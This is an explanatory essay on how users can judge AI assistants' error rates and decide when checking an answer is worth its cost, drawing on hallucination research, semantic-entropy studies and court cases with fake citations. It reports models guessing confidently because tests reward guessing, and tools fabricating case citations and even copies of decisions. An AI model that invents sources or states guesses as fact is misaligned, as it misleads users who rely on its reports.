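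Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and they looked for failures that people would find absurd. The exam is therefore not a fair sample of easy questions. Models have also made significant progress on it over six months, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. For both reasons, ordinary easy questions should produce fewer errors than the exam did.

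Someone who trusts an answer because the assistant handled a similar question well last week is relying on the assistant to be consistent. Inconsistency is a larger problem on harder work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid program spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts. Even small error rates add up over many questions. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, someone who asks it 20 questions has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

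### Why an average may not fit a particular question

An average error rate combines questions that an assistant almost never gets wrong with questions that it often gets wrong. Suppose 90% of the questions people ask concern well-documented facts, on which an assistant is wrong 2% of the time, and the other 10% concern obscure ones, on which it is wrong 40% of the time. The average error rate is 5.8%, which doesn't match the risk for either kind of question. The risk for an obscure question is about seven times as high as the average.

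Models learn from text collected up to some date, so they have particular difficulty with facts that are more recent. Jackson and colleagues' quiz barely tested this, because fewer than 2% of its questions concerned information that first became public in 2025, the year they ran it. Web search partly solves the problem, but the assistant then has to find a current page instead of an old one. It could easily give outdated election rules, for example, if they have changed since the last election and the old version is still online.

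Local questions have the same problem, in their case because less has been written about them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes several voters who said they used chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. One of them, Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Even in the US Senate race, the chatbot told him that it had found less detailed material on the challenger's immigration policies than on the incumbent's, and that it had therefore avoided assuming she held her party's usual views. This was helpful for Johnson to know. For a county office, there may be nothing online except what the candidates have published about themselves.

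The subject of a question also matters. Jackson and colleagues divided their questions into six fields and found that three companies each had a model that led in at least one. They advise people to choose a model according to the field they need it for, and warn against assuming that its results will carry over to questions of a different difficulty.

People also tend to ask about things they don't know and couldn't easily find, and these are likely to be things less has been written about. A published error rate is therefore a starting point. A user should raise it for an obscure, recent or local question and can lower it for one that any encyclopedia would answer.

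### Why models guess

A model could in principle decline to answer when it doesn't know the answer, but many answer anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

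Their explanation has two parts, corresponding to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every statement in the collection is true. They imagine using the model as a judge of statements, half of them true and half false, where the model accepts a statement if it assigns it more than a certain probability. If m is the share of statements it misjudges, then in simplified form

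error rate when writing ≥ 2 × m − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ

For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because every person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the text it learned from, and pretraining tends to make it small, so the bound depends mainly on m. Some facts follow patterns, and a model can learn to judge them well. But nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday, so the model can do little better than chance at judging a birthday it has never seen. With m near one half, the bound implies that any date the model states will nearly always be wrong.

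The size of the problem depends on how many facts are rare. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of things that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the share that the sample missed. Kalai and colleagues apply it to training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong right after pretraining. Models seldom miss Einstein's birthday, which appears in many texts, but they may well miss one that appears in only one obituary. This gives a mathematical reason to be more suspicious of answers about obscure people and places.

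Some errors have causes other than missing facts. The same DeepSeek model, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK," answered "two" or "three" in ten trials, although the prompt contained the word. A model trained to reason step by step counts the single D reliably. Models also repeat mistakes that are common in their training text.

The second stage of training, post-training, is supposed to make a model more useful and truthful, and it could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it fails to do so because of how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," so a guess can only help, as on a multiple-choice exam. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure, and developers want high scores. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined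 gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

This argument doesn't measure how much of the guessing these incentives cause, but later results fit it by showing that developers can reduce guessing when they try. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut its hallucination rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucination isn't inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though few people would want it as an assistant.

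Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a model gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, and at 90% it is nine. The net score from Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of one, so a model could raise its score by giving answers that are only 51% likely to be right. That threshold may be fine for trivia, but it is too low for questions about medicines. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies too much between users and uses for a general test to capture. Users know more than a test designer can about the harm an error would do in their own case.

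### When a check is worth its cost

A user who would otherwise rely on an answer should check it when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the average saving from checking. People don't necessarily follow this ordinary cost–benefit reasoning, but it distinguishes cases that the error rate alone would not. The amounts of money in the examples below are invented.

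Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for the deadline to appeal a court ruling. The assistant has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a call to the court's office would reveal an error 95% of the time. The appeal is worth $20,000 to the user, so checking saves 0.05 × 0.95 × $20,000 = $950 on average. The call takes 20 minutes, which costs $5 at $15 an hour, so the call is well worth making.

Suppose a user asks a question like Doyle's, about which city appears on an album cover, and the answer has a 28% chance of being wrong. Spending two minutes with online maps would catch an error 90% of the time and take 50 cents' worth of the user's time. If the user is only curious, being wrong might cost them the equivalent of a dollar. The check would then save an average of 0.28 × 0.9 × $1, or about 25 cents, which is less than it costs. The album answer is therefore not worth checking, even though it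 is more than five times as likely to be wrong as the answer about the court's deadline, which is worth checking.

Users rarely know p, but they can work out how large it must be for a check to be worthwhile. The break-even value is c / (d × L). For the appeal, it is about 0.03%, or one chance in 3,800. No published error rate is anywhere near that low, so the user can decide to phone without knowing how accurate the assistant is. For the album cover, it is 56%, so a check is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

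The assistant's error rate determines whether to check only between these extremes. Suppose a wrong answer about a museum's opening hours would waste a $10 trip, and checking the museum's website would cost 50 cents and catch an error 95% of the time. Checking is then worthwhile if the assistant is wrong more than 5.3% of the time, so a user should check at an error rate of 28% but not at 2.6%.

A similar calculation can use the real error rate from the midterm study. If 5.9% of answers about how to vote could mislead a voter, and a 50-cent check of the state's election website always revealed the problem, then checking would be worthwhile for anyone who valued their vote at more than about $8.50. The threshold would probably be lower for users of the less accurate chatbots.

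L is often smaller than the full loss a mistake could cause, because users would notice some errors in time anyway. If a spreadsheet formula produces an obviously absurd total, the user will fix it before sending out the paychecks, and an earlier check would have saved only a few minutes. L equals the full loss only when the error would otherwise go unnoticed until the damage was done.

The rule also assumes that a check never rejects a right answer, but a check against a poor source can. Suppose the assistant is wrong about the museum's hours only 3% of the time, and the user compares its answer with an old travel site that contradicts correct answers 5% of the time. If believing the site when it is wrong also wastes a $10 trip, checking saves about 29 cents on average in caught errors but loses about 49 cents in false alarms, so the user would do better not to check than to use that site.

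People seldom need to check the whole of a long answer. They can decide separately for each claim, based on how much harm a mistake would do. In an answer about voting, a mistake in the district's history does no harm, but a wrong registration deadline could keep someone from voting, so a reader with only two minutes should check the deadline.

Checking a word suggestion before picking it is almost always worth the time. Typists who are about to pick a word are already looking at it, so comparing it with the one they have in mind takes almost no extra time. If the comparison took an extra tenth of a second and a wrong pick took as long to fix as a wrong autocorrection, 5.5 seconds, checking would save time whenever more than one suggestion in 55 was wrong. Early in a word, the share of wrong suggestions is far higher than that. Consulting the list in the first place is less often worth the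 time.

### When no check is possible

Sometimes the user can't check, and has to choose between relying on the answer and going without it. If B is the benefit of acting on a right answer, relying makes sense only when

(1 − p) × B > p × L

or, put another way, when p is less than B / (B + L). Suppose a traveler with a nut allergy photographs a menu in a language they can't read, and the assistant says that one dish contains no nuts. If the meal is worth $20 to them and a severe reaction would do $10,000 worth of harm, the chance of error has to be below 0.2%. They should order something else, such as plain fruit. If the same person wants to send their host a friendly greeting, and a clumsy one would do about as much harm as a good one would do good, they can rely on any translation that is more likely right than wrong.

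Kalai and colleagues propose the same calculation for models, but here the user's own stakes set the penalty. A user who would lose nine times as much from a wrong answer as they would gain from a right one needs an answer that is more than 90% likely to be right.

If a waiter then turns up who speaks the traveler's language, asking them can't prevent an allergic reaction, because the traveler was going to reject the dish anyway. But it can recover a good meal that the traveler would have missed, so checking can prevent underreliance as well as overreliance. If the assistant is right 97% of the time, a reliable answer from the waiter is worth about 0.97 × $20, or $19.40, and takes a minute's conversation. In general, someone who would otherwise reject an answer should make a reliable check when (1 − p) × B is greater than c.

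Users can't always go without an answer. A passenger with two trains about to leave and no time to ask anyone has to board one of them, so what matters is whether the assistant's answer is more likely to be right than their own best guess. In other cases, users can reduce the harm a wrong answer could do without checking the answer. For example, if a chatbot gives a voter registration deadline that is a week too late, a voter who registers the day they read it will still be on time, provided the real deadline hasn't already passed.

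### When checking costs as much as doing the work

An assistant saves work when an answer takes less time to check than to find. Suppose a user can build a reference list in ten minutes, or check one built by the assistant in two. If the assistant's list is bad 20% of the time, and the user then has to start again, the average time is 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 minutes. If checking also took ten minutes, the average would be 12 minutes, which is longer than building the list without the assistant.

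Summaries are a common example, since a user has to read the original report to find out whether its summary leaves out anything important. If that takes two hours, at $15 an hour, reading the report costs $30 with or without the summary. The user therefore has to choose between accepting the summary unchecked and reading the report.

If the summary has a 10% chance of omitting something important and an omission would cost $100, relying on it loses $10 on average. Not reading the report saves the reader $20, so relying on the summary is better. If an omission would cost $1,000, the average loss is $100, so it is better to read the report. The summary then saves little, unless it helps the reader navigate the report.

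A guess is useful when it narrows the search. A mechanic who doesn't know why an engine stalls might have to test twenty parts, and an assistant that names the fuel pump gives them one to test first. They save most of the work if the pump is faulty and lose only the time for one test if it isn't.

### How a better tool can let more errors through

When a tool improves, p falls, and some checks that used to be worth making no longer are. This can increase the number of errors that users act on. Suppose a tool gives wrong answers 20% of the time, and its users check everything and catch 90% of the errors. They then act on wrong answers 2% of the time. If a better tool is wrong only 3% of the time but its users stop checking, they act on wrong answers 3% of the time, which is 50% more often than before.

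Stopping may still be the right decision for them. Suppose an undetected error costs $10 and a check costs $1. With the old tool, checking saves 0.2 × 0.9 × $10 = $1.80, which is more than the check costs. With the new one, it saves only 27 cents. Users of the old tool lose an average of $1.20 per answer: $1 for the check and 20 cents for the errors it misses. Users of the new tool, who don't check, lose 30 cents. They act on more wrong answers but are 90 cents better off per answer.

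A new tool used without checking lets through fewer errors than an old tool with checking only if its error rate is lower than the old rate multiplied by the share of errors that checking missed. If checking catches 90% of errors, the new tool has to make fewer than a tenth as many. In the earlier example with 60% accuracy, cutting the hallucination rate from 59% to 4% is just enough, because unchecked answers from the better model would contain 2.6% errors, compared with 2.8% in checked answers from the worse one.

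The saving disappears if users misjudge either the error rate or the loss. The 3% may be an average, in which case someone who has stopped checking and asks an obscure question runs a much higher risk than they think. A better tool's remaining errors are also likely to involve facts that few sources mention, which take longer to check. People also use better tools more. Someone who asked 100 questions a month and acted on wrong answers to 2% of them made two mistakes. If the better tool leads them to ask 1,000 and they act on the 3% of answers that are wrong, they make 30 mistakes, although they also get 970 right answers.

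Errors may also cost people other than the user. Suppose someone uses the better tool to write a leaflet for patients, and each error costs the writer $10 in corrections and readers another $30. A check would save 0.03 × 0.9 × $40 = $1.08 overall, slightly more than the $1 it costs. But it would save the writer only 27 cents, so a writer who considers only their own costs will not check.

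## Checking an answer in a field you do not know

Someone who asks an assistant about tax law because they know nothing about it can't judge the reply by rereading it. Nor can they trust a reply because it seems to address the question well. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 1,042 questions and rated the written answers for how directly they addressed the question and how well they matched an expert's answer. Models that scored higher on directness tended to score lower on correctness (a rank correlation of −0.46). That figure is uncertain with only 15 models, but it doesn't support using directness as a sign of correctness.

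Users therefore need checks that take little knowledge of the field. The table lists seven, roughly in order of cost.

| Check | What it takes | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough bounds | Seconds, and a related number the user knows | Wrong units, impossible totals | Any plausible figure |
| Asking again in a fresh conversation | A minute | Guesses that change each time | A mistake the model repeats |
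| Asking a different model | A minute or two | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Mistakes both models make |
| Opening the cited source | A minute or more per citation | Sources that don't exist or concern something else | A real source that is wrong or outdated |
| Finding an independent source | Minutes to hours | Errors by the assistant or its source | Errors that sources copy from one another |
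| Testing a consequence | Depends on the test | Answers that predict the wrong result | Wrong answers that predict the right result |
| Asking someone who knows | A favor or a fee, and a wait | Most errors, including a badly framed question | Errors outside the person's specialty |

### Rough bounds

People can often work out limits on the right answer without knowing the answer. Suppose an assistant says that a new refrigerator uses 40 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to $180 a month, so someone whose entire electricity bill is $120 knows the figure is wrong. The assistant may have given the figure for a month. This kind of check takes only a few seconds and catches misplaced decimal points and confused units.

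Looking for contradictions within an answer takes just as little effort. Manrique and colleagues' questions went through several stages of review by legal staff, yet one still had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A reader with no legal training could see that one of the two figures must be wrong, but not which one.

Checking an answer against bounds won't catch a plausible error, such as a voter registration deadline that is two weeks too late. Users can check an answer exactly when they can redo the arithmetic. Fan and Liu (2026) interviewed 18 university students for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, and one had started checking calculations and counts by hand after finding errors in them.

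### Asking again in a fresh conversation

A model generates text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The answers tend to vary more when the model has no firm basis for them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. A user can check for this by repeating the question in a new conversation with any memory feature turned off. A new conversation is needed because the model builds on earlier text, including its own mistakes.

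Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. Work out the share of answers in each group (f₁, f₂ and so on) and combine the shares into a score, the semantic entropy: −(f₁ ln f₁ + f₂ ln f₂ + …).
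4. Treat the answer as suspect if the score is above a chosen threshold.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the score is 0. If seven mean one thing, two another and one a third, it is 0.80. If all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. As an example of answers that differ in meaning, one of the models sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C as the target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes named G12D.

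Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 79% for semantic entropy and 69% for a similar score based only on wording. Semantic entropy also produced some false alarms. When a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" on some tries and "1 October 1998" on others, the method counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

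Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they include. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and asked those questions afresh. Users can do this by hand for the one claim that matters. If a long reply about an appeal includes a 30-day deadline, they can open a new conversation and ask how long they have to appeal, without mentioning the 30 days.

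### Why a stable mistake passes

Asking a question repeatedly can't catch a mistake that a model makes every time. If all ten answers give the same wrong date, they form one group and score 0, just as ten correct answers would. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for arbitrary errors, and they acknowledged that it doesn't help when a model has learned a common misconception from its training text.

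These stable mistakes matter more as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models of various sizes trivia and science questions and sampled 15 further answers to each. Larger models made far fewer errors that changed from one try to the next, but about as many stable errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Semantic entropy ranked wrong answers above right ones 82% to 92% of the time for the changeable errors, but only 36% to 54% of the time for the stable ones, which is roughly the same as guessing.

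A newer study, *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), found similar trouble with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026. Semantic entropy scored between 48% and 62% on seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, between 39% and 99% of the wrong answers had formed a single group. Some of this comes from grouping the answers by a numerical measure of similarity, which can put two long summaries together even if one figure differs. On the set where the share was 99%, a version of the method that kept the degrees of similarity, instead of sorting answers into groups, scored 75%.

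Pawar and colleagues also used the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, which can show uncertainty even when the answer never changes. A score based on these probabilities did better than standard semantic entropy on all seven sets with GPT-5.4, reaching 81% on the best set. But chatbot users normally see only the words, and in many cases the model still assigned high confidence to wrong answers by this measure.

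If an AI tool changes its answer when asked the same question again, the user has good reason to doubt it, but an unchanged answer may add little reassurance. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people from a graduate computer science course asked models hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time overall, and 48% of the time when at least 80% of the tries agreed on it. Agreement was more informative for a smaller model told to reason step by step, whose error rate fell from 42% overall to 28%. When fewer than 80% of the tries agreed, both models were wrong more than 60% of the time.

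These were difficult questions for 2025 models, and a model can look consistent on multiple choice because it favors a certain position in the list of options. Newer tests have found stable errors on other tasks. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports that in a test on legal documents, a model called Astra never changed its label for 28 of 30 items, and six of those 28 labels were wrong. Asking again in another language doesn't reliably expose errors either. In *FirmCORe* (2026), a test about possible collaborations between companies, models gave the same wrong answer in both languages for 21% to 39% of question pairs, depending on the model.

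Asking an AI tool "Is this right?" can be a weaker check than asking the original question again. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then on text that gave a different cure. The models gave the new cure when asked for it, but when asked to confirm a cure, they accepted both the old one and the new one. The same could happen with a tax rate or a court rule that has changed, since people who write new web pages seldom mention that the old ones are wrong.

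Asking a model to confirm an answer can still help, because a model that can't name an obscure answer may be able to recognize it. Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to recognize a fact before they could produce it. To test whether the model is simply agreeing, the user can propose a conflicting answer in a separate conversation. If the model confirms a 30-day deadline in one and a 60-day deadline in the other, neither confirmation is evidence of the actual deadline.

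### Asking a different model

A second model can catch a stable mistake that it doesn't share. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and a second model agrees with 810 of the 900 right answers. If the second model also gives 2 of the 100 wrong answers, the two models agree on 812 answers, of which about 0.25% are wrong. If it gives 50 of the wrong answers, they agree on 860, of which about 6% are wrong.

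The general formula is

chance of error after passing a check = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × k)

Here p is the chance of error before the check, m is the chance that a wrong answer passes, and k is the chance that a right answer passes. A check is useful only to the extent that m is smaller than k.

Disagreement between the models does not prove that the original answer is wrong. In the first case, the models disagree on 98 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so the original answer is right almost half the time when they disagree. In the second, it is right 64% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a reason to look further, and simply switching to the second model's answer would be a mistake.

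Models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

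These percentages can't be used directly in the formula, because they leave out the questions the second model gets right. Suppose the second model misses half of the questions the first model misses, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of that half. It then repeats 30% of the first model's mistakes, and agreement between the two lowers the chance of error from 10% to 3.6%.

Tan and colleagues give a more direct figure, finding that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a stable mistake. At that rate, agreement would lower the chance of error to about 1.2%. The questions had open answers, which allow many more mistakes than a list of four options. But both models are old, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that two of today's leading models would share more mistakes.

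Models may be more likely to share mistakes in specialist subjects. On Manrique and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is partly because a few questions depended on recent rulings or on documents that the models hadn't seen. Taking the most common answer from all 15 models gave 84.3% accuracy, lower than the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote still beat eleven of the models, so it would help someone who didn't know which model to choose. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is true for someone who already uses one of the other four, each of which beat the vote.

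Asking a second model is usually better than asking the first one again. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared ten answers from one small model with two answers from each of five. The mixed set was better for telling right answers from wrong ones. Disagreement between models was most informative when the original model kept giving the same answer, which is where repeated asking fails. The method worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation.

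A user who checks one model's answer with a second model should choose one from a different company and ask it the question without showing it the first answer, since a model may go along with a suggestion. If both models search the web, the user should check which pages they used, because two models that read the same outdated page can give the same wrong answer.

### Opening the cited source

Assistants often cite sources, which let the user check an answer against something other than the model's own output. This check can be decisive. For example, if a legal brief cites a court case, a search in a legal database will normally show within a minute or so whether the case exists.

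*AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, is a public list of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, most of them fake citations. The list had 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. By October 10 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. The list grew by about five cases a day, though some additions may be older decisions. The true number of fake citations must be higher, because Charlotin generally counts a case only when a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material.

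Legal citations are easy to invent convincingly because they follow a fixed pattern. Charlotin points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether one exists is to look it up. Even an expert therefore can't spot a fake citation just by reading it, but almost anyone can expose one by searching for the case.

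A defense lawyer skipped this check in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York. *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in his brief did not exist. He said he had found his cases through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. After the court questioned him, he filed two more documents with false citations. In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

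He could have discovered the problem without looking up all 60 cases. Because 14 were fake, looking up five at random would have had about a 75% chance of exposing at least one, and looking up ten would have had about a 95% chance. One fake would have been reason enough to check the rest. At two minutes each, ten lookups take 20 minutes.

Users have to look up a citation outside the tool that supplied it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), after opposing counsel couldn't find the cases that the lawyers had cited, the lawyers gave the court what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT, which had supplied the citations, had also written the copies. In a Louisiana case in May 2026, a clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations in the filing.

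Finding the source is not enough, because a real source may not support the answer. In a ruling reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), the judge wrote that a manual check "would have instantly shown" that the citations were fake or inaccurate. But he did not count as fabrications any real cases on the right topic whose holdings the brief had completely misrepresented. Someone has to read and understand the decision to catch that kind of error.

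Tools that retrieve real documents before answering are less likely to cite fake sources. However, in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), legal research tools of this type still got 17% to 33% of answers wrong. A non-lawyer can confirm that a case exists, and can often find a quoted sentence by searching the text. But they may not be able to tell whether the sentence is part of the court's ruling or a summary of the losing side's argument, or whether a later court overruled the decision.

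### Finding an independent source

A source is independent if it would not repeat the assistant's mistake for the same reason, so counting the places where an answer appears is not enough. For example, someone who saw the wrong city for Mogwai's album cover on Quora, and again in Google's extract from Quora, had found only one source.

Users can look for signs of copying without knowing the subject. Two pages with the same unusual wording probably come from the same source, as do two that link to the same article. Neutral search terms also help. A search for "30 days to appeal" will favor pages that mention 30 days, including pages about other courts, while a search for "time limit for appeal" with the name of the court can turn up a different answer.

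The best source is often the organization that sets or records the fact. A court's office can confirm its own filing deadline, and an election office can confirm the last day to register. These offices can make clerical errors, but they don't depend on someone else's account of the rule. No office can settle whether a medicine is safe or why a war began, so the user has to judge the evidence or rely on someone who can.

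An official page can still mislead a reader who doesn't know which page applies. A court may have one deadline for civil appeals and another for criminal appeals, and someone who doesn't know this could use an accurate page to confirm a wrong answer. Before accepting that a page confirms the tool's answer, the user should check the page's date, the place it covers and the kind of case it describes.

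### Testing a consequence

Some answers are hard to check directly but imply something the user can observe. Suppose an assistant says a radiator is cold at the top because air is trapped inside. If so, opening the small valve at the top should let out air before any water comes out, and the radiator should then warm up. The user doesn't need to understand heating systems to see whether this happens.

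A good test has a result that would be surprising if the answer were wrong. Suppose the assistant's diagnosis has a 20% chance of being wrong, and air comes out 95% of the time when the diagnosis is right but only 10% of the time when it is wrong. Seeing air come out then lowers the chance of error from 20% to about 2.6%, by the formula above. Suppose the user instead checks only whether the room is colder than usual, which is true in 95% of cases where the diagnosis is right and 90% of cases where it is wrong. Finding the room colder feels like confirmation, but it lowers the chance of error only to 19%.

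An assistant can help design a test of its answer. The user can ask it what they would expect to see if the answer were wrong, and write down the prediction before running the test. The assistant may suggest a weak test, but it can't control the result. One student Fan and Liu interviewed did something similar with programs, finding problems by running the code.

A user can also check an answer's consequences against documents. If a tax deduction exists, the instructions for the tax form should include directions for claiming it. Not finding them is a reason to doubt the answer but doesn't prove it wrong, because the user may be looking at the wrong form.

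Such tests vary widely in the time and effort they take. Opening a valve takes a minute, while finding out whether a fertilizer improves a lawn takes a season and an untreated patch of grass for comparison. Some tests would cause the harm that the user wants to avoid, so nobody should, for example, take two medicines together to find out whether they interact.

### Asking someone who knows

Experts can find errors in the question as well as in the answer. Suppose a user asks whether they can deduct the cost of a home office. In the United States, the answer depends on whether they are self-employed or an employee. A user who doesn't know this may not mention their employment status, but an accountant would ask about it. Without that detail, an answer could be accurate and pass all the other checks but not apply to the user.

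Expert help costs more than a search and often involves a wait, but the user can reduce the cost by bringing a specific claim and its source. An accountant, for example, can probably check such a claim much faster than they could research the question from scratch. However, seeing the assistant's answer may influence the expert, so when the stakes are high, it makes sense to ask for the expert's own answer first.

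Experts also make mistakes, and some questions have no settled answer. Manrique and colleagues edited 93% of their questions at least once before approving them, but the contradictory phrase "thirty percent (10%)" remained. Of the five multiple-choice questions that all 15 models got wrong, they attribute the errors on one to ambiguity and on another to a legal doctrine that remains in dispute. A lawyer asked about that doctrine would help most by saying that lawyers disagree about it.

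An expert may also profit from a particular answer, as the surgeon does in Darby and Karni's example. A user can ask one mechanic to diagnose a car and another to repair it, so that the first gains nothing by exaggerating the fault.

### Judging a source also takes knowledge

Each of these checks replaces one judgment with another. A user who can't judge an answer about tax law can look for a source, but then has to judge whether the source is reliable and whether it applies. If that takes knowledge of tax law, the user seems no better able to check the answer than before. If they look for a second source to confirm the first, they have to judge that one too.

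One student in Fan and Liu's study accepted a wrong answer on an unfamiliar point of tax law and concluded that judging AI output depends on understanding the field. Other students used methods that seem to need less knowledge. One asked for a link to each paper and checked that the paper existed, while another treated agreement between different AI responses as a check. These are the students' own accounts, and Fan and Liu did not test whether the methods worked. Most of the 313 students in the accompanying survey said they verified AI output, but fewer said they had become better at judging its accuracy.

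The student is right about some checks and too pessimistic about others. Deciding whether a ruling supports an argument takes legal training, but anyone who can use the database can find out whether the ruling exists. A user who knows nothing about heating can see that a radiator has warmed up. A user who doesn't know the law can ring a court about its deadline, because they only need to know that the court sets it. In these cases the chain of sources ends at something the user can judge. The answer could still be wrong, since the clerk might misread the calendar, but the chance of error may be low enough for the decision at hand.

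Some skill in checking seems to carry over between subjects. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a questionnaire about habits such as verifying AI output and learning how models fail. People with higher scores used a wider range of checks and were better at telling true claims from false ones in a fact-checking task with a chatbot. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching people to check would make them more accurate. High scorers on the questionnaire may have known more about the claims.

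Users most need knowledge of the field when they have to apply a general rule to their own situation. US tax law, for example, lets businesses deduct expenses that are "ordinary and necessary". A photographer can find this rule on an official page, confirm that it is current, and still not know whether it covers a new suit. To find out, they need examples of how the authorities have applied the rule, or an accountant who knows those examples. They can choose an accountant without knowing tax law by checking a public register of licenses, although a license doesn't guarantee that the accountant is right about the suit.

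The alternative is to learn enough of the field to notice errors. That is too much work for one question but may be worthwhile for someone who will ask many. Suppose an introductory tax guide takes three hours to read and the reader's time is worth $15 an hour, so reading it costs $45. If the guide lets the reader settle simple questions that would otherwise each need a $5 phone call, it pays for itself after nine questions.

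## Judging a tool by its record when its errors are hidden

Checking answers one at a time is slow, so people who use an assistant every day also form a general opinion of how far to trust it. Typists can form this opinion within minutes, but someone who asks an assistant questions may get hundreds of answers without learning which were right. Psychologists who studied how people judge advisers in this situation found that people rely heavily on how often the adviser agrees with them.

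### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Suppose a user and an adviser answer the same yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, express this as

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a is the user's accuracy and b is the adviser's. A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 66% of questions, and with a 70% accurate adviser on 58%. Counting agreements therefore puts the two advisers in the right order. But it makes both look worse than they are, and it shrinks the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 8. To have an 80% chance of telling them apart by the usual statistical test, the user would need about 570 questions with each adviser. About 60 would be enough if someone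 told the user which answers were right.

The gap shrinks further as the user's own accuracy falls. A user who can only guess is right half the time (a = 0.5) and will agree with any adviser half the time, even one who is always right or always wrong. The users who most need help therefore can't judge an adviser by counting agreements.

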